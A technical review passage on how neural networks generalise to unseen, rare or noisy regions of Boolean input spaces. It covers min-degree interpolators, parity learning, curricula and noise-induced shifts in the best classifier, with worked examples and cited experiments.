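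People also differ in how they classify a case left out of training. Conaway and Kurtz (2016), in *Similar to the category, but not the exemplars*, taught 30 undergraduates to sort squares that varied in size and shading into two categories. The examples followed an XOR pattern with one of the four corners missing, so one category had examples in two corners and the other in only one. The instructions did not encourage participants to look for a rule. They then sorted nine new squares from the missing corner, without feedback. Nine people put at least six of these squares into the category with examples in only one corner, which completes the XOR pattern. Twenty put most of them into the other category, which had the closer examples, an answer that corresponds to OR. One person fell in between.

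Conaway and Kurtz had designed the experiment after finding the same split in a neural network trained by ordinary backpropagation. The network learns to reconstruct the examples of each category through a shared hidden layer, rather than learning category labels directly, and it assigns a new item to the category for which its reconstruction is more accurate. With the same settings, some random starts led to the XOR completion and others to OR. For some settings, at least 65 per cent of starts gave XOR, so the title of Thornton's 1996 paper is too sweeping. Small hidden layers of two to five units and high learning rates favoured XOR.

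Conaway and Kurtz also found that in every XOR-completing run they inspected, the hidden units encoded only one of the two features, for example size, so the network had to reconstruct shading from size. It learned that shading rises with size in the category with two corners and falls with size in the category with one corner. A square from the missing corner fits the falling relation.

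## What is learned when part of the input space is never sampled?

If one row of a truth table is missing from the training data, two Boolean functions fit the rest, and each additional missing row doubles that number. Suppose a function has five input bits and one of them never changes while the data are being collected. Half of the table is then missing, and 65,536 Boolean functions fit the 16 rows that remain. For some kinds of network, researchers can predict which of the fitting functions training will produce by writing Boolean functions as polynomials.

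### The Fourier–Walsh expansion

Let x₁, …, xₙ be bits coded as +1 and −1, so that XOR is the product x₁x₂. Every real-valued function of these bits equals a weighted sum of products of the bits, and only one set of weights works:

f(x) = Σ f̂(T) χ_T(x)

The sum runs over all sets T of bits. χ_T(x) is the product of the bits in T, or 1 if T is empty, and the weight f̂(T) is the average of f(x)χ_T(x) over all 2ⁿ inputs. This sum is the Fourier–Walsh expansion of f. No bit needs a power above one, because each bit is 1 or −1 and its square is always 1.

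For example, the majority vote of three people is ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃). If all three vote +1, this is ½(3 − 1) = 1. If one votes −1 instead, it is ½(1 + 1) = 1. The degree of a function is the number of bits in the largest product with a nonzero weight, so this majority function has degree 3. Parity of n bits is the product of all n bits, so it has degree n.

### A bit that never changes

Suppose x₁ is +1 in every training example. Then (1 − x₁)Δ(x) is zero on all the training data for any function Δ, so f(x) and f(x) + (1 − x₁)Δ(x) have the same outputs there, however much data there is. If f is XOR, which is x₁x₂ for ±1 inputs, and Δ is x₂, the second function is x₁x₂ + (1 − x₁)x₂ = x₂. A network can therefore fit the data by copying x₂, but it will be wrong on every input where x₁ is −1, because XOR equals −x₂ there.

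Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, hypothesised that gradient descent tends to produce such low-degree replacements in several common architectures. If so, half the squared error, averaged over all inputs, equals the "influence" of the frozen bit, which is the probability that flipping this bit changes the correct output.

In one example, x₁ determines which pair of bits is multiplied. The correct output is x₂x₃ if x₁ = +1 and x₃x₄ if x₁ = −1. With x₂ frozen at +1, the low-degree replacement outputs x₃ in the first case and x₃x₄ in the second. Flipping x₂ changes the correct output only when x₁ = +1, so the influence of x₂ and the predicted error are both ½. A function that fitted the training data but output 0 on every unseen input would have an error of ¼. The low-degree function has the larger error because it is off by 2 on a quarter of all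 inputs, while the other is off by 1 on half of them, and squaring gives larger misses more weight.

### The min-degree interpolator

When a function mixes products of several sizes, "lower degree" needs a more exact definition. In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) define a function's degree profile as the list of the sums of its squared weights at each degree, from highest to lowest. For the majority of three, the profile is (¼, 0, ¾, 0). The lower of two profiles is the one with the smaller value at the first entry where they differ. The min-degree interpolator is the function with the lowest profile among functions that reproduce every training example exactly.

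The min-degree interpolator must meet a stricter condition than having the lowest possible degree. Suppose the target is x₁x₂ + x₁x₃x₄ and x₁ is frozen at +1. Both x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ and x₂ + x₃x₄ fit the data and have degree 2. Only the second is the min-degree interpolator, because the first uses x₁x₂ where x₂ would fit equally well. This interpolator is always unique, because if two different interpolators shared the lowest profile, their average would also fit the data and have an even lower profile.

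Abbe and colleagues illustrate the idea with the three voters. Suppose voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1 in the training data. Then (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) is zero in every example, and adding any multiple of it to the majority function changes nothing in training. Adding x₃/2 times this expression cancels the product x₁x₂x₃ and leaves

½(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃),

which has degree 2. If voters 1 and 2 do both vote −1, this function equals 2x₃ − 1. It gives −3 when voter 3 also votes −1, which has the right sign. When voter 3 votes +1, it gives +1, so one voter outvotes two. The correct function treats all three voters alike, and this one does not. Still, none of the four kinds of network that Abbe and colleagues trained on this task, with 37 irrelevant bits added to the input, recovered the symmetric function.

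### Parity with one input missing

For n-bit parity with a single missing input a, we can calculate the min-degree interpolator exactly. Consider the product

P(x) = (1 + a₁x₁)(1 + a₂x₂)⋯(1 + aₙxₙ).

At x = a every factor is 2, so P(a) = 2ⁿ. At any other input at least one factor is 0, so P(x) = 0. The functions that are zero on all the training rows are therefore the multiples of P, and every function that fits those rows has the form x₁x₂⋯xₙ + cP(x) for some number c.

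Let p be the correct answer at a, which is the product a₁a₂⋯aₙ and so is +1 or −1. Multiplying out P gives the term p·x₁x₂⋯xₙ, plus terms of lower degree. The weight on the full product in the fitted function is thus 1 + cp, which is zero only if c = −p. The value at the missing input is then

p − p·2ⁿ = −(2ⁿ − 1)p.

For XOR without (−1, −1), the learned function is x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is Ma and colleagues' polynomial in ±1 coding. It predicts −3 at the missing input, where the correct answer is +1. For 4-bit parity, the prediction at the missing input is −15 times the correct answer. The sign is wrong for any number of bits, so rounding the output to +1 or −1 always gives the wrong answer there.

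The transformers that Abbe and colleagues trained on XOR came closer to this prediction than Ma and colleagues' did. To compare them, note that every function of two bits that fits the three rows has the form

αx₁x₂ + (1 − α)(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

Abbe and colleagues call α the leakage, which is 0 for the min-degree interpolator and 1 for XOR. At the missing input the function equals 4α − 3, so its squared error there is 16(1 − α)². Their transformers, which received 15-bit inputs, had a weight on x₁x₂ close to zero, so they must have output nearly −3. The error estimated earlier for Ma and colleagues' transformers corresponds to a leakage of about 0.4 and an output of about −1.4. It is unclear why the two results differ. Both outputs have the wrong sign, because the output is positive only when the leakage exceeds ¾.

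The errors can be much larger when more inputs are missing. Suppose a network learns 3-bit parity only from inputs with at most one −1. The min-degree interpolator is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2, which continues in a straight line:

| Number of −1s in the input | Parity | Min-degree interpolator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (seen) | +1 | +1 |
| 1 (seen) | −1 | −1 |
| 2 (unseen) | +1 | −3 |
| 3 (unseen) | −1 | −5 |

This is a simple model of length generalisation, the ability to handle longer problems than those in training, with the number of −1s standing for length. If the training inputs contain at most r −1s, the interpolator's average squared error on k-bit parity is larger than the square of the binomial coefficient (k−1 choose r). For 15 bits and r = 6, that is more than nine million. Abbe and colleagues also trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary feedforward network, on 15-bit parity. The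 lower r was, the less weight the learned function gave to the product of all 15 bits and the more it gave to products of fewer bits.

### Which networks follow the rule?

Abbe and colleagues proved the rule for three simple models and tested it by experiment in others.

| Model | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random features, target depends on a few of very many bits | theorem | min-degree interpolator in the limit |
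| Diagonal linear network, one frozen bit, small starting weights | theorem | weight on the frozen bit close to zero |
| Two-layer linear network, one frozen bit, small starting weights that meet an extra condition | theorem | the same |
| Deeper linear networks | conjecture with a supporting experiment | the same |
| Encoder-only transformer | experiments | very close to the min-degree interpolator |
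| MLP with four hidden layers; very wide two-layer network | experiments | noticeable leakage |

A random features model is a network with one hidden layer whose hidden weights are random and fixed, so training changes only the output weights. In a single hidden unit, the squared weight on a product of k input bits is typically of the order of d⁻ᵏ, where d is the number of input bits. Building that product from these units therefore takes output weights whose total squared size is of the order of dᵏ. Gradient descent that starts from zero ends at the fit whose output weights have the smallest total squared size. With 100 input bits, replacing a product of two bits with a single bit reduces the total squared size needed for that term by a factor of about 100, so the model makes this replacement wherever the data allow.

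The theorem depends on the activation function. Random ReLU units have unusually small components along products of three, five or any larger odd number of bits. Abbe and colleagues trained a model built from these units on x₀x₁x₂ + x₀x₃x₄x₅ with x₀ frozen. The model replaced the first term with x₁x₂, as predicted, but split the second equally between x₃x₄x₅ and x₀x₃x₄x₅.

The theorems for linear networks rest on a different argument and cover only linear targets. A linear target contains no products, so the only possible replacement is a constant in place of the frozen bit. If all weights start near zero, the output bias learns fastest, because the gradient of every other parameter is multiplied by other tiny weights. By the time those weights have grown, the output bias already accounts for the constant part of the target, leaving almost no error for the frozen bit to correct.

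There is no such proof for transformers. The experiments used encoder-only transformers, in which every position can receive information from every other. In the hardest of the three main tasks, the target was a sum of 15 products of neighbouring bits arranged in a circle, and no training example had −1 in all of the first three positions. Rotating the bits around the circle leaves the target unchanged but can change the value of its min-degree interpolator, and the transformers still learned that interpolator.

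### Where the bias weakens

The theorem for random features assumes that most input bits are irrelevant. When nearly all of them matter, the bias toward the min-degree interpolator can disappear. Abbe and colleagues trained transformers on 4-bit parity with one bit frozen and no irrelevant bits, and the transformers almost recovered the correct function. When a few irrelevant bits were added, they learned the min-degree interpolator instead. Thornton's networks for 4-bit parity also had no irrelevant inputs, so the theorem does not cover them, although their errors went in the direction it predicts.

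A large learning rate also weakens the bias. In an MLP trained on XOR without (−1, −1), leakage increased with the learning rate but stayed below 0.5 until the rate was so large that training failed. By the formula above, even the network with the most leakage below that rate would have output less than −1 at the missing input.

Causal masking, which most language models use, lets each position receive information only from itself and earlier positions. Abbe and colleagues tested it on XOR of two bits in a 16-bit input, with one of the two frozen at +1. The result depended on where the bits stood and on whether the transformer had position embeddings, which are learned numbers that mark each position:

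| Target | Frozen bit | Leakage without position embeddings | Leakage with position embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₀x₁ | x₀ | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| x₀x₁ | x₁ | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| x₁₄x₁₅ | x₁₄ | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| x₁₄x₁₅ | x₁₅ | 0.47 | 0.01 |

In the first row, the average function learned without position embeddings was 0.45x₁ + 0.55x₀x₁. When x₀ is −1, this equals −0.1x₁. The sign is right, but the output is so close to zero that it barely distinguishes between the two answers.

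In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) found a task on which a transformer did not follow the min-degree rule. The target was the AND of 20 bits in 0/1 coding. Half of the training inputs were all ones, and the other half had a single 0 among the first 15 bits, so the last five bits were always 1. The test inputs were either all ones or had a single 0 among the last five bits. The min-degree interpolator ignores bits that never vary in training, so it would be right on only half of the test inputs, but a causal transformer was right on all of them.

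Zhou and colleagues explain the result by measuring simplicity as program length in RASP-L, a small language whose operations are easy for a transformer to carry out. One line of RASP-L can search the whole input for a 0, and leaving out the last five bits would complicate the program. They add that the result is specific to transformers and does not hold for MLPs.

Neither group regards the findings as contradictory. Abbe and colleagues describe this as a boundary case, since every input bit matters to the target. That seems fair, but the training sets also differ. Zhou and colleagues' contains only 16 distinct inputs, out of the 32,768 that end in five ones, whereas Abbe and colleagues usually trained on every input outside the unseen region. The AND experiment therefore also tests how a transformer behaves when trained on very few distinct examples.

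### Inputs with more than two values

Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, let each input take the values −1, 0 and 1. The target was x₁x₂, and at least one of x₁ and x₂ was 1 in every training example. The polynomial x₁ + x₂ − 1 still fits and has the lowest degree. A transformer settled very close to this function instead:

½(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²)

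Its degree is 4, but it can be described simply as the smaller of x₁ and x₂ for all nine combinations of the three values. At (−1, −1) it gives −1, as OR does in the Boolean case. The transformer had apparently learned a function that is simple to describe but not simple when measured by polynomial degree. Yet on another task, where the target was the constant 1 and x₁ was frozen, a transformer learned the constant, which is the lowest-degree fit.

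Random features models can also fail to learn the lowest-degree function that fits the data. With the activation (1 + z)² and inputs that can each take at least three values, a model trained on the constant 1 with x₁ frozen at 1 learns ⅖x₁ + ⅗ when there are very many inputs. Pushkin and colleagues proved that these models learn the lowest-degree function if the n possible values of each input are coded as the nth roots of unity, which are n evenly spaced points on the unit circle in the complex plane. With two values, these points are +1 and −1, which is the Boolean case. Very small hidden weights also restore the lowest degree, at least for suitable polynomial activations.

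### Marcus's identity task

Input coding was already central to an older dispute about networks and rules. In the book chapter *Relations between Variables*, Marcus (2001) considers four training examples in which the output repeats the input: 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000. When Marcus asked people what the output for 1111 would be, they generally answered 1111. A network with one input unit and one output unit per digit, trained by backpropagation only on even binary numbers, which end in 0, generally answered 1110.

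The min-degree rule would predict this result, although Marcus published the simulations in 1998, long before anyone had formulated the rule. The last output unit is supposed to copy the last digit, which is a function of degree 1. That digit is always 0 during training, so the constant 0 fits the training data just as well and has a lower degree.

Marcus derives the failure from the equations of backpropagation. The algorithm changes each weight in proportion to the activity of the unit it comes from, so the weights from an input unit stuck at 0 never change. It adjusts the weights into an output unit using only that unit's error, so the first three output units can learn to copy their digits without changing the weights into the fourth. All four share the hidden layer, but each has to learn separately how to use it.

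For linear units, we can work out the average answer. The weights leaving the last input unit keep their random starting values, which don't affect the rest of training. If those values are as likely to be positive as negative, switching this unit on raises the last output as often as it lowers it. Averaged over many random starts, the last digit of the answer to 1111 is therefore 0, the same as for 1110.

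The result changes if a single input unit receives the whole number. The training inputs are then 10, 4, 14 and 0, and a linear output unit computes mx + b. Any two of the examples force m = 1 and b = 0, so the network outputs 15 when given 15, even though it has never received an odd number. But Marcus notes that a network with this coding can represent only uniform rules of this kind. It could not learn, for example, which telephone number belongs to which place in the phone book.

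The single unit is not better in general either, because the function "the largest even number that does not exceed the input" also fits all four examples. If that were the intended function, 1110 would be correct and the single unit's answer would be wrong.

### Elman's reply and shared weights

Marcus made the same objection to a network designed by the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman. The network predicts the next word of a sentence and has a separate unit for each word. After training on sentences such as "a rose is a rose", the network did not continue "a blicket is a" with "blicket". Earlier training on other sentences containing "blicket" did not help.

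By Marcus's account, Elman's 1998 reply showed that the network could generalise a function that was not one-to-one, within the region covered by training. Marcus answered that his objection concerned one-to-one functions outside that region. If this account is accurate, Marcus's answer is correct, but it applies only to networks in which each unit has to learn its own weights. A network that uses the same weights in several places can apply what it learns in one place to the others.

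Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this in *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization*, for a simplified attention layer that weighs inputs by position only. If each position has its own embedding, training on short inputs leaves the interactions among all later positions at zero. If the weights depend only on the distance between two positions, all pairs the same distance apart share one parameter. The layer then generalizes to longer inputs exactly when short inputs already use every parameter the target function needs.

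Both versions of the layer learn a kind of min-degree interpolator, but Chen and colleagues measure the degree profile using different building blocks for each. This choice can determine what function is learned in an unseen region. Suppose the target is 4x₁ + 3x₂ and x₂ is frozen at +1 during training. A learner that receives the two bits separately will learn 4x₁ + 3, which is wrong when x₂ = −1. If the learner receives only the combination 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂, the lowest-degree fit is five times that combination, which is correct for every input.

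## How do the frequency and noise of sampled inputs change the target?

An input that training never samples has no effect on the loss. An input that turns up once in a million draws has a small effect, and under ideal conditions that is enough to settle the network's answer. Suppose a designer wants the function f, and every input x has a probability P(x) above zero. The expected squared error of a network that computes g is then

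Σ P(x)(g(x) − f(x))²,

where the sum runs over all possible inputs. No term is negative, so the sum is zero only if g equals f on every input. Changing the probabilities makes some terms larger and others smaller, but the same function still brings them all to zero. If (1, 1) made up one in a million of the inputs to XOR, XOR would still be the only loss-optimal function on the four rows.

This argument also assumes that the network can represent f, that the examples pair the right inputs with the right labels, and that training reaches the lowest possible loss. If any of these assumptions is false, the probabilities can change which function the network computes.

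### Fitting XOR with a linear model

A model that cannot represent the intended function must be wrong somewhere, and its loss is usually lowest when the large errors fall on rare inputs. Take two independent bits, each 1 with probability p, and fit a linear model to their XOR, which is x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. The only part the model cannot represent is the product x₁x₂. To find the best linear substitute for it, expand

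(x₁ − p)(x₂ − p) = x₁x₂ − p(x₁ + x₂) + p².

The left side averages to zero and has no correlation with x₁ or x₂, so no linear model can capture any of it. The best linear fit to x₁x₂ is what remains, p(x₁ + x₂) − p². Putting this into the formula for XOR gives the loss-optimal linear function:

2p² + (1 − 2p)(x₁ + x₂).

The share of XOR's variance that this function explains also depends on p. With q = p(1 − p), XOR is 1 with probability 2q, so its variance is 2q(1 − 2q). The residual is −2(x₁ − p)(x₂ − p), which has variance 4q². The explained share is therefore 1 − 2q/(1 − 2q).

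| p | Output for (0, 0) | Output for (0, 1) and (1, 0) | Output for (1, 1) | After rounding at ½ | Variance explained | Accuracy on the training distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 1.96 | OR | 98% | 99.99% |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 1.62 | OR | 78% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | constant | 0% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 1.62 | 0.82 | 0.02 | NAND | 78% | 99% |

The intended function is XOR in every row of this table, and only the frequency of 1s changes. OR is wrong only on (1, 1), which makes up 1 per cent of the inputs at p = 0.1. A designer who tested a model that computes OR on fresh inputs from the same source would measure 99 per cent accuracy. If the four inputs were equally common in use, its accuracy would be 75 per cent.

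The rounded function is OR for every p below ½ and NAND for every p above it. When p is near ½, the model's outputs barely differ between inputs. At p = 0.49, they are about 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52. As p approaches zero, the formula approaches x₁ + x₂, the polynomial that fits XOR when (1, 1) is missing from the data. For a linear model, then, a very rare row has almost the same effect as an absent one. A network with hidden units can fit the rare row as well if it trains for long enough.

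### Parity on uniform inputs

If a network is large enough to represent parity, then parity is the function that minimizes the loss whatever the input probabilities are, as long as none is zero. The probabilities still affect whether gradient descent finds parity in a reasonable time.

Suppose the correct output is the parity of k relevant bits out of d. When all inputs are equally likely, no group of fewer than k bits has any correlation with the output. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) notes a related fact, that the parities of two different sets of bits are uncorrelated. A network that has found four of five relevant bits has thus made no progress that shows up in the loss, and there are 75,287,520 ways to choose five bits out of 100. Functions in which changing an input from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0 are much easier to learn. *The Probably Approximately Correct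 Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) explains that the correlation of each single bit with the output is enough to identify the relevant bits of such a function.

The examples contain enough information to identify the parity. In 0/1 coding, each example is a linear equation modulo 2 whose unknowns record which bits are relevant, so Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, can find the relevant bits from little more than d random examples. But *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that gradient descent with even a tiny amount of noise in its steps cannot learn parities in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of bits.

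Results of this kind usually show that for any given algorithm, some parity must be hard to learn. They leave open whether a particular parity, such as the parity of all the bits, is hard. In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) proved that when a network has one hidden layer of ReLUs, slightly perturbed gradient descent fails to learn any fixed parity above a minimal size.

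Smaller parities are within reach, but the outcome depends on the training budget. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained a small transformer on uniform 18-bit inputs with nine relevant bits and correct labels. Each run lasted up to 10,000 steps:

| Distinct training examples | Accuracy on the training examples | Accuracy on fresh examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% |
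| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% |
| new examples at every step | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The transformer mostly memorised when trained on 2,400 examples, and with 80,000 it did no better than chance, even on its training examples. When Paren increased the number of training steps with the number of examples, to 100,000 steps for 80,000 examples, accuracy rose to 100 per cent on both. The earlier failure therefore came from optimisation, since neither the data nor the architecture had changed.

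### Inputs that reveal the relevant bits

Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, made parity easier to learn by changing the distribution of inputs but not the function. The correct output is the product of an odd number of relevant bits, each +1 or −1. Half of the inputs are uniformly random. In the other half, the relevant bits are all +1 or all −1, with equal probability, and the remaining bits are random. An odd number of equal bits multiply to their shared value, so in this half each relevant bit equals the correct output. Over the whole distribution, each relevant bit has a correlation of ½ with the output, and each irrelevant bit has none.

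At the start of training, the gradient for a weight on an input bit depends mainly on how strongly that bit correlates with the output. Daniely and Malach proved that the first step gives some hidden units nearly equal weights on all the relevant bits and almost no weight on the others. These units respond to the sum of the relevant bits, which determines their parity, so the output layer can learn to compute the parity from these units. A linear model on top of fixed features cannot learn the parity unless the number of features or the size of its weights grows exponentially with the number of relevant bits.

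The uniform half matters too, because if all inputs came from the other half, copying a single relevant bit would fit them as well as parity does. The proof covers only parities with very few relevant bits, at most on the order of the tenth root of the total number of bits. Constructing these inputs also requires already knowing which bits are relevant.

Biasing every bit in the same direction requires no such knowledge. Suppose the bits are independent and each has average μ, so that μ = 0 means uniform inputs and μ near 1 means that −1 is rare. Multiply the parity of k bits by one of its relevant bits. That bit now appears squared and drops out, which leaves a product of k − 1 bits with average μᵏ⁻¹. Multiplying by an irrelevant bit gives a product of k + 1 bits with average μᵏ⁺¹. Two unrelated quantities with averages μ and μᵏ would also have a product that averages μᵏ⁺¹. The covariance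 with the output is therefore

μᵏ⁻¹ − μᵏ⁺¹ for a relevant bit, and 0 for an irrelevant one.

For parities of two or more bits, both are zero on uniform inputs. With five relevant bits and μ = 0.98, each bit is −1 only 1 per cent of the time. When the output is −1, exactly one relevant bit is almost always −1, so the relevant bits are easy to identify.

Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, mixed such sparse inputs with uniform ones. In their main experiment, they trained a network with four hidden layers to learn the parity of five bits out of 100. The network either received the mixture in random order, as in ordinary training, or followed a curriculum, training first on the sparse inputs alone and then on everything. With the curriculum, 100,000 examples were enough for every parity they tried, whereas ordinary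 training with few sparse inputs needed a million for the parity of five bits.

Training in random order and training with the curriculum used the same mixture and the same correct outputs, so the loss-optimal function was also the same. The two differed in how often sparse inputs appeared early in training. In the random order, the uniform inputs swamped the sparse inputs' contribution to the gradient. When half of the mixture was sparse, this was no longer a problem, and the curriculum even increased the number of training steps.

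Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi also proved that, if sparse inputs are rare enough, a two-layer network with the curriculum learns parities of six or more bits in a number of steps roughly proportional to d, while a fully connected network of similar size without it stays close to chance for that long. The proof that the curriculum network learns relies on training one layer at a time with an unusual loss function, so the experiments with ordinary training are important. They also show that the curriculum hardly helped with the target ½(x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆), apparently because it mainly speeds up learning of the lowest-degree product.

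In *Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions*, Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025) gave each input bit its own average, drawn at random between −η and η. If the output depends on a fixed number k of the bits, then with high probability all k of them correlate with the output. The paper proves that about d² examples are enough to learn such a function of d input bits, compared with about dᵏ⁻¹ for the hardest such functions on uniform inputs. With 100 input bits, six of them relevant, that is 10 thousand examples instead of 10 billion, ignoring constant factors.

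The number of training steps in the theorem grows as η to the power −2(k + 1), a factor of 10¹⁴ for six relevant bits and η = 0.1. In the experiments, though, a two-layer network learned x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ faster as η increased from 0 to 0.5, and the plateaus that interrupted its progress on uniform inputs gradually disappeared.

Other input distributions share this drawback with the uniform one. For any fixed averages μᵢ, the product of the terms (xᵢ − μᵢ) over the relevant bits has no correlation with any smaller group of bits, so it is as hard to detect under that distribution as parity is under the uniform one. Whether a function is hard in this sense depends on both the function and the distribution, and choosing the bias at random makes a hard combination unlikely.

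### Does a small sample help for the same reason?

In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) found that simpler networks also learn faster from fewer examples, as Paren's transformer did. Every small random sample is slightly biased, but their tests count against this bias as the explanation. They trained a two-layer network on the parity of six bits out of 20. Gradient descent converged in 1,500 steps with 16,384 random inputs, but needed more than 2,000 with the whole truth table of 1,048,576 rows, and each of those steps took far more computation.

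In a sample of 16,384, a bit's average is typically about 1/128 away from zero. By the formula above, a relevant bit's covariance with the output is then only about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. The speed-up remained when Liu and colleagues removed the bias by choosing small samples in which every bit averaged exactly zero, both overall and among inputs with the same output. When they gave freshly drawn inputs the same biases as the small sample, training sped up much less.

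However, training first on a small sample with random labels sped up later learning about as much as using the correct labels did, even though random labels contain no information about which bits are relevant. Liu and colleagues attribute the effect to the output layer, whose weights grow faster when chance patterns in a small sample keep recurring. Larger output weights produce larger gradients in the first layer, where the network has to find the relevant bits. Rescaling the layers' initial weights could close the gap between small and large samples. Correlations with single bits can therefore explain the benefit of strongly biased inputs, but not most of the benefit of a small sample.

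### Noise in the labels and in the inputs

Random errors in the labels usually leave the best classifier unchanged. If every input has the same chance of being mislabelled, and that chance is below ½, the correct label is still the more common one for each input, so the intended function still has the fewest expected errors. With squared error, the outputs that minimise the loss move closer to ½ but round to the same values. Label noise can still interfere with training. In Paren's experiments with up to 40 per cent wrong labels, ordinary feedforward networks often memorised the errors, while transformers handled the noise better but did worse on parities of many bits.

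Errors in the inputs can change which classifier is best, because they attach the label of one input to another. Suppose the true input is x and its label is f(x), but the network receives z, a copy of x in which noise has flipped each bit independently with probability r. The best answer for z is the label that is more probable, averaged over the inputs that could have produced z.

Take AND of two uniform bits with r = 0.3. If the network receives (1, 1), the true input was also (1, 1) only if neither bit flipped, which has probability 0.7² = 0.49. Answering 0 is thus right slightly more often than answering 1. The table gives the probability that the correct label is 1 for this and two other cases:

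| Input received | AND, uniform bits, 30% flips | XOR, uniform bits, 30% flips | XOR, p = 0.1, 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| (1, 1) | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Best classifier | constant 0 | XOR | constant 0 |

If noise independently flips each of two uniform bits with probability 0.3, XOR is still the best prediction of the original label from the noisy bits. The XOR of the noisy bits matches that label when neither bit or both bits flip, which has probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. This probability stays above ½ for any flip rate below ½.

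In the last column, 1s are rare and the noise is weaker, but the best classifier is again a constant. A received 1 is more likely to be a flipped 0 than a true 1, since 0.9 × 0.2 is larger than 0.1 × 0.8. The input (0, 1) was therefore most probably (0, 0) before the noise, and the XOR of (0, 0) is 0. On these noisy inputs, always answering 0 is right 82 per cent of the time, and XOR is right 68 per cent of the time. Neither the bias nor the noise would have this effect alone. A large enough network trained on clean inputs could still learn XOR at p = 0.1, and XOR is still the best classifier for uniform bits when 20 per cent of them are flipped.

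For AND, the margin on noisy inputs is tiny, with the constant right 75 per cent of the time and AND right 74.5 per cent. On clean inputs, AND is always right and the constant is wrong a quarter of the time. Whether the constant is a mistake therefore depends on the inputs the network will receive in use. A designer who wants the fewest errors should prefer the constant if a faulty sensor will go on flipping 30 per cent of the bits, and AND if the noise comes only from how the training data were collected. The unrounded probabilities also retain more information than the rounded answers, and anyone who knew the flip rate and the input frequencies could work backwards from them to AND or XOR.

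### Transformers trained on noisy inputs

For uniform inputs, the Fourier–Walsh expansion shows which functions can change sign under the noise. Averaging over the flips multiplies every product of j bits by (1 − 2r)ʲ. At r = 0.3, a single bit keeps 40 per cent of its weight and a product of three bits keeps 6.4 per cent. Parity is a single product, so its weight shrinks but its sign doesn't change. The majority of three, ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃), becomes 0.2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − 0.032x₁x₂x₃, which has the same sign as before on all eight inputs. Many other functions change sign on some inputs because products of more bits shrink more.

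In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested what transformers learn in both situations. They began with parities and with majorities of an odd number of bits, for which the intended function is also the best classifier on noisy inputs. On three majority tasks with 2,000 noisy examples each, the median of 300 transformers came close to the best possible accuracy. At modest noise levels, the median transformer outperformed the best of 300 LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads its input one element at a time. On the parity of four bits out of 20, many networks of both kinds failed to learn the function, but transformers succeeded more often.

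Peters and colleagues then generated 3,200 random functions, each depending on a few of 10 bits, and trained transformers on 5,000 examples of each function, with flip rates of up to 30 per cent. Accuracy on fresh noisy examples was close to optimal, with little overfitting. On clean inputs, however, the transformers computed the intended function only if it was nearly the same as the best classifier for noisy inputs. Tests on noisy data alone would not have revealed this problem.

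The best classifier for noisy inputs is usually less sensitive than the intended function. A Boolean function's sensitivity is the average number of input bits that would change its output if flipped individually, which is 2 for two-bit XOR and 0 for a constant. A random function of n bits has an average sensitivity of n/2. Peters and colleagues derive a formula for large n that gives the best classifier for noisy inputs an average sensitivity of about 0.34n at a flip rate of 20 per cent and 0.24n at 30 per cent. Noise lowers sensitivity only on average, and they give a six-bit function for which it makes the best classifier more sensitive.

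The transformers may have failed simply because they minimised the loss, but earlier experiments had shown that transformers prefer functions of low sensitivity, and this inductive bias may have added to the error. To separate the two explanations, Peters and colleagues looked for an intended function that was more sensitive than the best classifier but almost as accurate on noisy inputs. They chose one that depends on eight of the 14 bits and outputs 1 when exactly three or four of those eight are 1s.

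At the experiments' flip rate of 20 per cent, we calculate that an input with two 1s among its eight bits has a 52 per cent chance of having had three or four before the noise. The best classifier therefore outputs 1 for two, three or four 1s, while the intended function does so only for three or four. Including inputs with two 1s lowers the sensitivity from 3.5 to about 2.6 and raises the accuracy on noisy inputs by only 0.4 percentage points. The two functions have almost the same loss, yet the transformers moved towards the less sensitive one. LSTMs also missed the intended function, but because they memorised the training examples.

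Adding a loss term that penalised low sensitivity let the transformers learn the intended function. (The paper's abstract calls this a penalty on high sensitivity, but its formula lowers the loss as sensitivity rises.) The penalty worked only for a narrow range of strengths. Choosing a strength also requires a reason to believe that the intended function is more sensitive than the one the transformer prefers, and the noisy data can't provide that reason here.

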